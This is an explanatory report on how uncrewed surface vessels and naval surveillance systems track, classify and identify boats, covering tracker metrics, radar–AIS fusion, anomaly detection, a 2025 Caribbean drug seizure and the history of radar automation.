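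### Marking by hand and by software

To mark a contact by hand, an operator watches the radar picture, places a cursor on an echo and tells the computer to acquire it. A manual from the radar manufacturer JRC describes a cross-shaped cursor for this. The computer then predicts, matches and updates as before. On the merchant-ship plotting aid, an officer can also draw acquisition zones, and the software marks anything that stays in them long enough.

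With hand marking, an operator starts a track only when they think an echo is worth following. They can skip a ferry that passes every hour and mark a faint echo in an odd place, but they can also overlook a boat or have more echoes than they can handle.

When software marks everything, no person chooses which contacts to track. The software uses the same rule to number a tanker, a fishing boat and a patch of clutter that lasts long enough. A track number no longer means that a colleague looked at the echo and found it interesting, and watchstanders have to pick out the important contacts from a much longer list.

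People still influence the result through settings they choose in advance, such as the map of areas to ignore. Herrmann and colleagues made theirs by taking the median of a large set of old radar scans, blanking out every cell with a consistently strong echo and adding a margin around each. This removes echoes from the coast, but a small boat inside the blanked area cannot get a track.

Without a map, the laser-ranging tracker in *Near-Shore Mapping for Detection and Tracking of Vessels* (2025) produced 33 tracks when the correct number was six. A carelessly made map can cause the opposite problem by recording docked boats as land, so that the tracker misses them when they leave.

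Track capacity is another such setting. The radar in *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* can follow only a fixed number of targets and accepts them in order of arrival. Once it reaches that number, a new target has to wait until an old track ends. A first-come rule like this would keep tracking a slow tanker that an operator could drop to follow a speedboat.

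ETHW's *McNally's Challenge, Conceptualizing the Naval Tactical Data System* describes an early US Navy system that laid track symbols over the raw radar picture. This let an operator see when a symbol had drifted off its echo. Operators on a watch floor that receives only finished tracks from a USV cannot make that check.

### Following a boat on video

Video trackers use the same cycle with boxes in place of radar echoes. A neural network draws a box around each boat in a frame, a Kalman filter predicts where each box will be in the next frame, and the software matches predictions with new boxes by how much they overlap. On a USV, though, the camera's movement makes the predictions less accurate, and boats pass in front of one another.

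*DMSORT* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tracker for uncrewed vessels that addresses both problems. The tracker compares successive frames to estimate how the camera moved, then corrects the predicted positions. A separate network turns the picture inside each high-confidence box into a list of 512 numbers. This network is trained to produce similar lists for pictures of the same boat and dissimilar lists for pictures of different boats.

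The software then multiplies the difference in appearance by a measure of how poorly the boxes overlap, and picks the matches with the lowest total. If a new box barely overlaps the predicted one, the software ignores appearance, since a similar boat on the far side of the picture cannot be the same one. Half-hidden boats often get low confidence scores, so the software makes a second pass over the low-confidence boxes, matching them by overlap alone. It keeps an unmatched track for 30 frames.

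### How researchers score trackers

An identity switch occurs when a boat's track number changes. Researchers count these switches, and they also use three broader scores:

- MOTA (multiple object tracking accuracy) adds up missed boxes, false boxes and identity switches, divides by the number of true boxes and subtracts the result from one.
- IDF1 pairs each boat with the one track number that fits it best over the whole video, and measures how many boxes agree with that pairing.
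- HOTA (higher order tracking accuracy) is the square root of detection accuracy times association accuracy. For each correct box, association accuracy takes the frames in which that number was on that boat and divides them by all the frames in which either the number or the boat appeared.

The same mistake affects the scores very differently. Suppose a tracker detects two boats perfectly for 100 frames, but the track numbers go wrong halfway through.

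| Halfway through the video | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two boats swap numbers | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Both boats get new numbers | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Either mistake barely lowers MOTA, because it counts two switches among 200 boxes. *VLA-ReID* (2026) also notes that detection errors often dominate MOTA. Of the three metrics, only HOTA rates the swap as worse. A navy that wants to know whether it can rely on track numbers should therefore look at HOTA and the number of switches before MOTA.

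### What the maritime benchmarks found

Tang and colleagues tested nine trackers on the Singapore Maritime Dataset, which contains videos filmed from the shore and from vessels. With a standard detector, DMSORT had the highest HOTA, 73.4 out of 100, and made 172 identity switches. Using its own, more sensitive detector raised its HOTA to 76.7 and reduced missed boxes from 16,479 to 13,489. However, false boxes rose from 8,597 to 10,425, and identity switches rose from 172 to 196.

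The same pattern held for most of the other trackers. Identity switches rose for eight of the nine when Tang and colleagues gave them the new detector, and the new appearance network where they could use one. The extra detections included boats that were half hidden or close together, which are the hardest to match. Tang and colleagues consider this a good trade because the trackers missed far fewer boats. The trade is reasonable for avoiding collisions, but less clearly so for a surveillance log that people use to reconstruct where a boat came from.

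These scores may also be higher than they would be on patrol in unfamiliar waters, where most boats would be new to the appearance network. Tang and colleagues trained the network on the first half of each video and validated it on the second half, so it had probably already seen many of the boats it was supposed to tell apart.

A later tracker kept track numbers much more stable. For a study of maritime surveillance, Zhao, Nie and colleagues (2026) filmed boats on the Yangtze River from a drone. On eight videos with glare, haze, darkness and a bridge that hid boats from view, their tracker made two identity switches, while a basic tracker called SORT made 56 with the same detections.

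Their tracker confirms a track after three matches and can recover a lost one for up to 40 frames, or 40 seconds at the one frame per second they used. It also compares the boxes' size, angle and direction of movement. MOTA rose only from 82.0 to 83.8, while HOTA rose from 65.9 to 72.8, so most of the improvement came from keeping the right number on the right boat. But eight videos from one stretch of river are a small sample, and boats hide one another less when viewed from a drone above than from a camera near the waterline.

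Some benchmarks test a narrower skill. For *MVTD*, Bakht, Ud Din and colleagues (2025) collected 182 videos, about 150,000 frames in total, from a camera on shore and another on a USV. Each tracker receives a box around one boat in the first frame and must follow it. This resembles hand marking, where a person picks the contact and the computer follows it, so the results don't measure whether software would mark the right boats.

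Fourteen trackers trained on ordinary videos scored between 50.0 and 68.7 out of 100 for how well their boxes overlapped the true ones. Bakht and colleagues then trained the five best on maritime videos, which raised their scores to between 71.9 and 75.1. Blurred images remained difficult, as did boats that blended into the water or passed behind something.

In *Benchmarking Vision-Based Object Tracking for USVs in Complex Maritime Environments*, Ud Din, Bakht and colleagues (2024) connected trackers of this kind to a USV's steering. The software turns the USV to keep the chosen boat in the centre of the picture and slows the USV as it gets close. They tested the system in simulation and at sea, and a tracker called SeqTrack performed best in difficult conditions such as dust storms. If the tracker switches to the wrong boat, the USV will follow that boat instead.

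### Combining radar, cameras and AIS

Each sensor can produce its own track of the same boat, so the software has to work out which tracks belong together. *NavEYE* (2026) does this for radar and AIS by comparing position, speed and course. It discards pairs that differ too much and matches the rest with the Hungarian algorithm. It outputs a weighted combination of the two sources while both are available, and switches to the other if one drops out.

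A weighted average of radar and AIS positions can depend heavily on the position a ship reports for itself. Liu and colleagues put the accuracy of AIS positions at about 10 metres. If the radar's typical error is 30 metres, the averaging formula gives AIS 90 percent of the weight. A ship that broadcasts a position 60 metres from its true one would then shift the combined track by 54 metres. If the false position is miles away, the software finds no match and shows two contacts, an unnamed radar echo at the ship's true position and a named AIS contact with no radar echo at the false one.

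Cameras are harder to combine with AIS because a picture does not directly give a boat's range. Software can calculate the range from the height of the camera and the angle at which it looks down:

range = height / tan(angle)

Zhao and colleagues' dataset comes from flights at 150 to 300 metres. At a height of 200 metres, an error of a tenth of a degree changes the calculated range of a boat 1,000 metres away by about 9 metres. From six metres up, the height of the Voyager's wing, the same error could put the boat anywhere between about 775 and 1,410 metres away. A USV therefore has to rely on radar for range.

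Zhao and colleagues also had to correct for the drone's own movement. When they matched camera tracks with AIS by distance alone, the correction raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 14 to 92 out of 100. A neural network that also used the boats' positions relative to one another scored about 98 with or without the correction. On one flight, two vessels had no AIS data, and the software correctly left them unmatched instead of giving them other ships' names.

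AIS can also help a tracker keep a continuous track on a ship. *Fusion of Sensor Measurements and Target-Provided Information in Multitarget Tracking* (2021) combined AIS with two long-range radars on the Italian coast over seven and a half hours. Its method kept a single track on a manoeuvring ship, while a method that processed the two sources one after the other broke the track. The new method also tracked ships that sent no AIS reports.

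Researchers often also use AIS to score trackers, which can penalise a tracker for finding dark vessels. In the Trondheim trial, Herrmann and colleagues' system tracked three fishing boats that were not broadcasting AIS. People on the scene had seen the boats, but the main error score relied on AIS and satellite positions and could count those tracks as false.

### How tracks go wrong

Two boats are most likely to swap numbers when they pass close to each other. If they are 30 metres apart and the radar's typical position error is also 30 metres, random errors make the wrong pairing look better on about one scan in four, even with perfect predictions. At 60 metres apart, this happens on about one scan in 13. The next scan may correct the mistake, but each wrong match also shifts the estimated course of one boat towards the other. If the boats turn while they are close together, the assumption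 that they held their courses can also favour the wrong pairing.

Radar often cannot separate boats that are close together. Liu and colleagues put the bearing resolution of X-band radar at half a degree to one degree. One degree at 5,000 metres is about 87 metres across, so two boats side by side within that distance may return a single echo. The software then assigns the echo to one track, while the other coasts on its predicted course. When the boats separate, the software may assign the tracks to the wrong boats.

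One ship can also end up with two tracks. A large ship's echo covers many radar cells, which the software groups into one detection. If the software splits the cells into two groups instead, one matches the existing track and the other may start a second track.

Herrmann and colleagues' system ran a similar risk, because its separate trackers for strong and weak echoes could both follow the same boat. To prevent duplicates, they stopped the weak-echo tracker from starting a track within 100 metres of a strong-echo track. But this rule could also keep a small boat alongside a cargo ship from getting its own track, and smugglers and pilots both bring small boats alongside ships. Without merging duplicates, a count of "unique vessels" like Saildrone's 170,000 in Danish waters would be too high.

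Wakes cause a different error. A camera network may learn that white water usually comes with a boat and include the wake in the boat's box. If a 10-metre boat has 30 metres of visible wake, the centre of the box is 15 metres behind the centre of the boat. This offset does little harm while the boat holds a steady course. But when the boat stops or turns sharply, the track may stay with the foam left behind until the foam fades. The software then marks the boat as a new contact.

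*Hull First, Wake Second* (2026) presents about 10,000 images with separate labels for hulls, wakes and other disturbed water, for testing which of these a detector relies on. Wakes and reflections can produce brief false detections that disrupt the numbering of real objects, as *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) found when tracking floating containers. Requiring several detections before confirming a track filters out many of these false detections.

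### Why a swapped number is worse than a lost track

When the software loses a boat, the log shows a gap. For example, track 41 might end at 02:10 and track 58 begin nearby at 02:12. Someone reading the log the next day can see that both tracks may belong to the same boat and can look for other evidence.

When a tracker swaps the numbers of two boats, the log shows no gap in either track. Suppose track 41 is a small fishing boat and track 42 is a similar boat that has spent an hour circling above an undersea cable. Neither broadcasts on AIS. They pass close together at 02:10, and the tracker swaps their numbers. Each track now joins the first half of one boat's journey to the second half of the other's. A patrol ship sent to inspect track 42 at dawn will board the fishing boat, while the boat that circled the cable leaves as track 41. Any type, name or photograph that the system attached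 to a number before the swap is now attached to the wrong boat. Confusion over a track number was also among the errors aboard the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

If one of the boats had been broadcasting, its AIS messages would have started to match the other track, and the software could have flagged the change. Because neither boat was broadcasting, a later reader would need the original images or radar data to find the change, and a USV may not have sent them ashore.

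The tracker may even have stored information about this uncertainty and left it out of its output. The strong-echo tracker in Herrmann and colleagues' system keeps up to 200 possible ways of pairing detections with tracks but reports only the most probable one. A log could at least record each time two gates overlapped, to give a later reader a list of places to check.

Cleaning up a log afterwards can hide tracking failures. Tang and colleagues' design includes an optional step, which they did not test, that fills gaps in finished tracks with estimated positions. Unless the log labels those positions as estimates, a reader cannot tell when the tracker had lost the boat. Zhao and colleagues' tracker reports a boat only in frames where it has a matching detection, so the gaps remain visible.

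## Classifying and identifying: deciding what the contact is

A track is enough to avoid hitting a contact, but not to decide whether to send a patrol ship after it. That decision requires working out what type of vessel it is, which vessel it is and what it is doing. These questions get harder in that order, because a good picture usually shows a vessel's type, but two ships of the same design can look identical, and a crew's purpose may not be visible at all.

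| Question | Main evidence | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What type of vessel is it? | Shape and size in an image, speed, engine noise | The software has never learned this type, or the crew has disguised the boat |
| Which vessel is it? | Name or hull number, AIS match, radio emissions, underwater sound | The name is too small to read, or the AIS broadcast is false or absent |
| What is it doing? | Past movements, what lies nearby, objects on deck | Innocent and hostile boats can move in the same way |

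Tracking software's predictions can be checked within seconds against the next detection. But a wrong type or name can stay on a track for hours, and a wrong guess about intent may never be discovered.

### What type of vessel is it?

To classify a picture, a neural network calculates a raw score for each type of vessel in its training data. It then converts the scores into shares that add up to one:

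share for a type = e^(score for that type) / (sum of e^score over all types)

Suppose a network has learned only cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats, and its scores for a picture are 2, 1 and 0. The formula converts these scores to shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the software labels the vessel a cargo ship with a confidence of 0.67. The formula has no share for "none of these". Scores of −5, −6 and −7 would produce the same shares, because only the differences between scores matter. The software can therefore label a patrol boat that looks like none of the three types as confidently as it labels a real cargo ship.

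Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) measured this problem on satellite radar images in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*. They withheld one of those three types from training, then checked whether the software was less certain about the withheld type than about the others. A score of 50 means its uncertainty separated the two groups no better than a coin toss. When they withheld tankers from one dataset, the best of six networks scored only 42.5 using the shares, so it tended to be more confident about tankers than about ships it had learned. Measuring how far each image lay from the average image of each known type scored 87.9 in the same test. On a second dataset, this method scored about 48 for tankers, so a navy could not rely on it either.

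The networks also did badly on images from a different satellite. One trained on the second dataset correctly classified 64.5% of the ships in the first, recognising 99.8% of the cargo ships but none of the tankers or fishing boats. Labelling every ship as cargo would have scored about the same, because 64.5% of the ships were cargo ships. These images come from space, so the figures don't carry over to a camera on a USV. Still, a navy that buys a classifier should ask for its accuracy on each type of ship, in images from its own sensors.

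Software that identifies vessels from underwater sound has a related weakness, in that it does worse on vessels it hasn't heard before. In *Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation for Open-Set Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition on Recording-Ordered Streams* (2026), the software wrongly rejected 30% of clips as an unknown type when it had trained on other recordings of the same vessel, and 45% when the vessel was new to it but of a known type. About three quarters of the test recordings that the researchers could match to a named vessel came from vessels in the training set, so the overall score was probably better than a USV would achieve in unfamiliar waters.

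Hostile boats are rare in training data and may be disguised. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, assembled 71,501 labeled vessels to train cameras that protect a port, but only 300 were uncrewed surface craft of the kind used in attacks. The resulting networks correctly labeled undisguised craft 84 to 96% of the time. In the Red Sea, however, Yemen's Houthi forces have attacked merchant ships with converted fishing boats, and some attack boats have carried dummies to make them look crewed. A camera that labels such a boat "fishing" describes its appearance correctly but misses the threat.

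### Which vessel is it?

A name or hull number on a boat's side is good evidence of its identity, but a camera has to be close to read it. Suppose a camera covers 60 degrees with an image 4,000 pixels wide. At 1,000 metres, each pixel spans about 26 centimetres, so a letter 30 centimetres high is barely more than one pixel tall. At 100 metres, it is about 11 pixels tall and may be legible. A zoom lens helps only if it is already pointed at the right boat.

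Most automatic identification therefore relies on AIS. The software projects each ship's last broadcast position forward to the time of the radar scan, matches it to a radar track, and adds the ship's name and stated type to that track.

Old broadcasts make this harder. A ship travelling at 12 knots covers about 370 metres in a minute. If it turned 30 degrees just after a broadcast, the software's estimate of its position a minute later would be about 190 metres off. The software might then give the ship's name to a small boat near the estimated position. Later broadcasts usually reveal the mistake. If the broadcast positions follow a radar track through several turns, they almost certainly come from the vessel on that track.

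A false broadcast position can produce a mismatch with radar, but a ship that broadcasts its true position under another ship's name will match perfectly. The software needs other evidence to catch this, such as a picture that shows a tanker when the broadcast says "fishing". Even such a discrepancy may be an honest mistake, because crews enter the name and type by hand, and Reifschneider notes that the entries are unreliable in practice.

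Many law-abiding small boats don't broadcast AIS, so a small boat with something to hide can stay silent without standing out. Silence is more suspicious from a large ship, which has to carry AIS. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) therefore presents software that uses satellite radar images to estimate the type and tonnage of dark vessels, which don't broadcast AIS. The software covers only some of the vessel types that maritime law distinguishes, because of a lack of data.

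Other signals can narrow the search. A receiver can compare the frequency and pulses of a ship's radar with a library, but the match is often to a radar model that many ships carry. Sound can sometimes identify a single ship. *ONCship* (2026) describes about 4,500 hours of underwater recordings paired with AIS data. Software trained on them ranked the right vessel first just over half the time and in its top five almost 70% of the time. That could help a watchstander choose which ship to check first, but a library that relies on AIS to label its recordings would not include a dark vessel that has never broadcast its identity.

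### A search for one known boat

Identification is easier when the system is looking for one particular boat. Barisic Kulas and colleagues built their drone system to do this, as part of the winning entry in the 2023 MBZIRC, a robotics competition in Abu Dhabi. The drone had two photographs of a target boat and had to find it among similar boats in about ten square kilometres of sea, without satellite navigation. A USV would then go to the boat.

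The team trained the drone's boat detector on 24,858 images, about a quarter of them computer-generated. Some showed the target or the same model of boat. But the system used a separate matching program to tell the target from other boats, and that program needed only the two photographs.

Before the flight, software cut the boat out of each photograph, recorded small distinctive patterns such as corners, and measured how much of each colour the boat contained. During the flight, the detector drew a box around every boat in view. The matching program removed blue pixels, which were probably sea, and white ones, which have no reliable hue. An operator could turn off this filter when searching for a blue or white boat. The program then compared the remaining colours and patterns with both photographs. A very close colour match was enough for it to label the boat a target. If the colour match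 was weaker but enough patterns also matched, it labelled the boat a "possible target".

The team tested the program on two sets of images from the competition. For comparison, they trained a neural network to recognise the target directly.

| Test set | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 513 images, 2 boats | Matching with two photographs | 99.6% | 54.0% |
| A | Network trained on the target | 86.2% | 11.7% |
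| B: 996 images, 3 boats | Matching with two photographs | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| B | Network trained on the target | 92.8% | 97.3% |

The matching program was almost always right when it reported the target, but in set A it failed to recognise the target nearly half the time. Barisic Kulas and colleagues show that it can fail when a boat is too far away. Distance can't be the whole explanation, because the boats in set B were smaller in the image on average. Each set included only one or two other boats, so the tests give little idea of how often the program would pick the wrong boat in a crowded harbour.

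When the program reports a match, the drone sends its video to an operator, who makes the final decision to confirm or reject the boat. If the operator confirms it, the system moves in for a closer inspection. Otherwise, the system clears its record of the match and starts a new search. The published design includes no list of rejected boats, so the drone might find the same wrong boat again.

Under this arrangement, the operator can stop the USV from going to the wrong boat, an error the program rarely makes, but has no chance to correct the program when it rejects the right one.

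### What is it doing?

Software that looks for suspicious behaviour usually looks for unusual movement, which is called anomaly detection. Some programs use fixed rules. *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies* (Hwang, Seo and colleagues, 2026) defines three kinds of anomaly in AIS data: a sudden jump in position, an abrupt change of course and speed, and a close approach to another vessel. For a jump, the method measures how far a reported position lies from a line between the positions before and after it. The distance must be at least three times the average for that stretch of track, while the reported course and speed stay normal. If a ship's positions usually lie within about 20 metres of the line, a report 100 metres away could count as a jump. Such a report may come from a faulty receiver or a false broadcast.

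Other programs learn what normal movement looks like. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a track into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild it. After training on ordinary traffic, it rebuilds ordinary tracks well and strange ones badly, so a large error can trigger an alert. But normal movement depends on the vessel's job. A trawler moving slowly back and forth may just be fishing. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) therefore divides fishing vessels into 25 groups by type and reported activity, and uses about a million track segments for training.

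A ship's location can also help classify it. Oliva, Tomei and Setola (2026), in *Geometry-Informed Maritime Anomaly Detection Using Probabilistic Roadmaps*, compared ships' routes in the Baltic with a map of feasible routes, and added features such as variations in speed and distance from undersea cables. Given one anomalous and one normal voyage, their classifier would rank the anomalous one as more suspicious about 84% of the time. This could help a watch floor decide which ships to check first, but an unusual voyage near a cable does not prove sabotage.

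All these methods start from AIS data, so they can't assess a boat that doesn't broadcast. When the software also takes the vessel's type from AIS, a dishonest crew can choose the standard for its movements by reporting a false type. Reifschneider instead proposes identifying the type by camera and measuring the movement by radar, then checking whether the two are consistent. A pleasure boat may pass a port quickly without causing alarm, but it would be unusual for one to head straight for a berth at 20 knots.

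The proposal checks a vessel's speed and its closing rate, which is how quickly it nears the protected place, against separate limits for each type of vessel. Reifschneider tested both checks on real approaches by harmless boats, taken from AIS data instead of radar, with a simulated attack added at the end. When the attacker posed as a pleasure boat and came straight in at 15 to 20 knots from within four nautical miles, the closing-rate check detected 94 to 95% of attacks. The speed check detected about 12%, because its limit for pleasure boats was 21.9 knots.

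An attacker can avoid both limits by approaching at an angle. At 20 knots and 60 degrees off the direct line, a boat closes at about 20 × cos 60° = 10 knots, just under the limit of 10.9. The closing-rate check then caught only 28 of 103 attacks, though the detour gives the defenders more time. The two checks together also flagged about one in eight harmless approaches by pleasure boats, and they work only when there is a specific place to protect, which a USV patrolling the open ocean may not have.

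The hardest problem is finding out whether an alert was right. According to Hwang and colleagues, most public AIS datasets have no labels for anomalies, and most of their tracks show routine voyages. Statistical rarity isn't a reliable substitute for labels, because rare movements aren't necessarily important and a dangerous close pass may not look rare. Researchers therefore often invent the anomalies they test for. Hwang and colleagues use a language model to choose where to insert them and how severe to make them, and *AIS-LLM* (2025) also describes tests with altered tracks. Such tests measure how well software finds changes that researchers thought of. *A Novel Evaluation Metric for Unsupervised Learning in AIS-Based Maritime Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that some other studies rely on people to inspect the flagged tracks. However, even an expert can't see the crew's intentions in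 a track.

Operators may never learn whether an alert at sea was right. A boat that stops above a cable may have engine trouble, for example, but nobody will know unless someone boards it. Even a search that finds nothing may leave doubt, because smugglers can throw their cargo overboard.

### The seizure of October 16, 2025

A drug seizure in the Caribbean is one of the few public cases in which the contact's identity is known. In January 2025, the US Navy announced a programme to connect uncrewed vessels with Coast Guard cutters and with operations centres at its 4th Fleet and Joint Interagency Task Force South (U.S. 4th Fleet, *Operation Southern Spear*, 2025). Saildrone had ten craft in the Caribbean and ten in the eastern Pacific, according to SIGNAL Media's *U.S. Navy Saildrones On*.

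On October 16, an uncrewed vessel detected and tracked a boat that the task force had already designated as a target of interest. A Navy ship intercepted the boat, and the Navy valued the seized cocaine at $81 million. The boarding established the boat's intent, which the uncrewed vessel's sensors could not have done.

The Navy published its account the following June. In the press release, *Navy’s unmanned vessels key to $81 million cocaine seizure in Caribbean*, Williams (2026) writes that the uncrewed vessel "detected and identified" the target. But the release also quotes Rear Admiral Carlos Sardiello, the fleet's commander, describing the ability to detect a target and have it "identified by our team on the watch floor".

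Both statements could be true if "identified" means something different in each. The vessel's software might have classified the boat and sent a picture ashore, where people recognised it as the one the task force wanted. Or the software might have proposed the match and people approved it. These would be very different levels of automation, and it isn't clear from the release which one the Navy used. In either case, the task force had already chosen the target, so the seizure isn't evidence that a USV can pick a smuggler out of ordinary traffic on its own.

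In August, Saildrone (2026) announced a $16.3 million order to extend its fleet's work in the region and said that one of its Voyagers had "directly enabled" the seizure. The company did not claim that the Voyager had identified the boat. But Breaking Defense's *Navy renews Saildrone’s counter-drug mission in the Caribbean, Eastern Pacific* credited the craft with a pivotal role in "tracking and identifying" it, and did not mention the watch team ashore.

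Neither the Navy nor Saildrone named the ship or gave the position, the weight of the cocaine or the number of arrests. They also published no log showing who or what first matched the boat to the task force's description, so outsiders can't tell whether a person or a machine identified it.

Even if people made the match, software may have limited the data they saw. William Byrne, Saildrone's director of strategy for defense, told SIGNAL Media that onboard programs select the relevant data and that the operator sees only that selection.

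### How much of identification to automate

Fast boats are a strong reason to automate more. Reifschneider points out that a boat at 40 knots covers five nautical miles in under eight minutes. In simulations where attackers turned towards their target within four nautical miles, the closing-rate check gave a median warning of 2.3 minutes, though the boats they imitated reach the speeds used on only about one trip in twenty. A watchstander who has to open a picture, study it and call a supervisor could use up most of that time. Most surveillance is less urgent. When a Voyager spots a slow fishing boat, there is usually time for someone to look at the picture.

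On an ordinary patrol, the number of vessels matters more. In a NATO trial in the Baltic in June 2025, four Voyagers detected and tracked hundreds of vessels a day, according to Schuler (2025) in *Unmanned Saildrones Track Russian ‘Shadow Fleet’ During NATO Baltic Sea Operations*. Saildrone's *Integrating USVs & AI into an Operational Maritime Environment* asserts that human operators cannot pick out abnormal behaviour in the crowded waters around the Arabian Peninsula. The company sells the alternative, so its claim needs independent support. Reifschneider cites some from a simulated security-camera watch, in which two thirds of operators missed an important event in the area they were watching and experienced staff did no better than novices. That supports using software to draw attention to a vessel, but not necessarily to decide what the vessel is.

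Communications can also fail, especially if an enemy jams them. A USV that needs approval from shore for every identification would then have to wait or abandon the task. The Abu Dhabi drone's small onboard computer can compare boats with photographs without help from shore, but the operator still needs a working link to confirm the match.

The best reason to keep a person involved is that people can use context. On February 19, 2025, an officer aboard the Coast Guard cutter Stone noticed a white line in the water on a drone's video as the aircraft turned. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, he asked the drone's operator to look again, and the line turned out to come from a fast boat of the kind smugglers use. The officer saw that the line was odd and knew how to get better evidence. But this is one success, and a service is unlikely to publish the hunches that came to nothing.

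People can also combine clues that a program may not have learned to connect. In August 2025, the crew of the destroyer USS Sampson became suspicious of a boat because it had too many fuel barrels and packaged cargo on deck in a known smuggling corridor, according to *U.S. Coast Guard, U.S. Navy Seize Nearly 1,300 Pounds of Cocaine* (Roberson, 2025). Fuel barrels alone prove little, since a fishing boat may carry spare fuel for a long trip. Software could learn to spot barrels, but it would need many examples of both smugglers and innocent crews to learn when barrels suggest smuggling.

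The harm a wrong identification can do depends on the action that follows it. In the Baltic trial, faster uncrewed vessels went to investigate what the Voyagers reported, so a mistake would mainly have wasted time and fuel. Software can reasonably start that kind of second look on its own. A mistaken boarding puts innocent people at risk, and a mistaken strike can kill them. *US Navy, Saildrone to use unmanned systems in expanded counternarcotics role* (Barrett, 2026) reports that US strikes on alleged drug boats had killed at least 196 people by June 22, 2026. Before any boarding or strike, a person should have to approve the identification, and should be able to check the original images and the track's history as well as the software's label.

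## Why some steps were automated before others

On many uncrewed vessels, software detects and tracks contacts, while people ashore still do much of the identifying. Several causes could explain this order. Satellite links may lack the bandwidth to carry video, and navies may have too few people to watch it. A step may be easier to automate if someone can check the result quickly, or if there are many examples to train software on. Navies may also keep people involved in a step because an error would be serious or because someone has to answer for the result.

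Engineers were automating radar decades before navies sent uncrewed vessels on patrol, so the history of radar offers a way to test these causes.

### Warships automated tracking first

In the 1940s, sailors found echoes on a radar screen by eye and plotted them by hand. As the number of aircraft grew, navies divided the work. A senior operator searched for new echoes and handed each one to an assistant, who followed it from scan to scan. This account comes from Emch and Kirkland's *Search Radar Automation*, a history of work at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which later developed the Navy's automatic system.

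Machines took over the arithmetic first. In rate-aided tracking, an operator marked an aircraft's echo on successive scans, and electronic circuits calculated its speed and direction. If two marks 10 seconds apart were one nautical mile apart, the aircraft was flying at 360 knots, and the circuits moved a cursor another nautical mile along for the next scan. Bell Telephone Laboratories also built equipment meant to track echoes automatically, and the Navy installed it on several cruisers. The equipment lost tracks and created false ones in clutter, but operators found the rate-aided part useful.

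The Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS), which brought digital computers into the combat information center, kept the same division of labour. In Commander Irvin McNally's 1955 outline, operators would pick out echoes and send their positions to a computer, which would maintain the tracks. According to ETHW, McNally expected people to do the detecting until technology allowed something better, though he and a colleague also asked for an experimental automatic detector.

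Engineers tried an automatic radar detector aboard the aircraft carrier USS Oriskany in the early 1960s. It used one fixed threshold, and clutter flooded the computer with false targets. Several improved versions also failed. But the same programme produced equipment that automatically detected and tracked friendly aircraft carrying radio beacons. A beacon sends a coded reply, so the computer didn't have to separate a faint echo from the background. Today's software has the same advantage with ships that choose to broadcast over AIS.

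In 1965, Alexander Kossiakoff of APL proposed comparing each echo with those around it, the principle behind the adaptive thresholds that radars use now. APL combined this with tracking software and tested the result on the destroyer USS Somers in 1973, where a 27-minute plot showed 143 tracks. A later version, SYS-1, went to sea on the USS Towers in 1978. It produced too many false tracks at first, so programmers changed the software. The ship's crew then ran it without the developers for 26 days, against more than 300 test flights. The Navy's evaluators found it significantly better than manual operation and recommended it for service, subject to minor conditions.

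Navy computers had been tracking hand-marked echoes for more than 15 years before the service had an automatic detector it trusted. Most ships got one even later. In 1981, Bath wrote in *Terrier/Tartar* that most ships still detected targets much as they had in the 1940s, although computers now calculated velocity from the positions operators marked.

These systems detected aircraft. Boats are harder to detect because they move slowly and sit among waves that also reflect radar. Two years after Bath, Thurber's *Advanced Signal Processing Techniques for the Detection of Surface Targets* still listed sea-surface radars among those that relied on a display and an operator. His team at APL was building automatic detectors for two missile ranges, one off California and one off Hawaii, where the Navy had to make sure no boats were in the way before it fired.

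### Merchant ships followed a similar order, with exceptions

According to Maritime Reporter (1981), the Norwegian company Norcontrol claimed to have installed the first collision-avoidance system on a merchant ship in 1969. Ten years later, the United Nations shipping agency IMCO, now the International Maritime Organization (IMO), issued *Performance Standards for Automatic Radar Plotting Aids (ARPA)* (1979), which required the equipment to track targets automatically. Manufacturers could choose between manual and automatic acquisition, the standard's term for marking a target to be tracked, but every set had to let an officer acquire targets by hand.

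IMO's *Performance Standards for Automatic Radar Plotting Aids (ARPAs)* (1995) still left automatic acquisition optional. IMO's *Adoption of the Revised Performance Standards for Radar Equipment* (2004) required it, but only for radars installed from July 2008 on ships of 10,000 gross tons or more.

Some manufacturers offered automatic target acquisition in some form long before regulators required it. *A Fully Automatic Marine Radar Data Plotter* (1971) described Digiplot, a computer that processed signals from an ordinary ship's radar. *Fully Automatic Radar Plotting Aid*, a January 1981 advertisement in Maritime Reporter, claimed that more than 325 Digiplots were at sea and promised "hands off" target acquisition. The advertisement doesn't establish how many small boats Digiplot missed. IBM's system for ships also acquired targets automatically, and *Multi-Stage Decision Approach to Prioritized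 Automatic Acquisition* identifies false targets from waves and land as the problem the system's software had to solve.

| Date | System | Who or what found the echo or vessel | Who or what calculated the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | Warship radar | Operator | Operators, by hand |
| Early 1960s | NTDS | Operator | Computer |
| 1971 | Digiplot | Computer, according to its maker | Computer |
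| 1978 | SYS-1 | Computer | Computer |
| 1979 | IMCO standard | Officer or computer | Computer |
| 2008 | IMO standard, large ships | Computer, with manual acquisition also available | Computer |
| 2020s | Cameras on uncrewed vessels | Neural network | Computer |

### The satellite link

On an uncrewed vessel, unlike on the warships, the sensor may be hundreds of miles from the nearest person. Toh wrote in 2017 that uncrewed surface vessels still depended on remote operators watching video to avoid collisions. That required a link with high capacity and little delay, which satellites could not provide.

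A camera that sends video at 4 megabits a second produces about 43 gigabytes a day. Suppose software on the vessel instead follows 50 contacts and sends a 200-byte report on each one every 10 seconds, which is enough room for a track number, position, course, speed and type. The reports add up to about 86 megabytes a day, one five-hundredth as much as the video.

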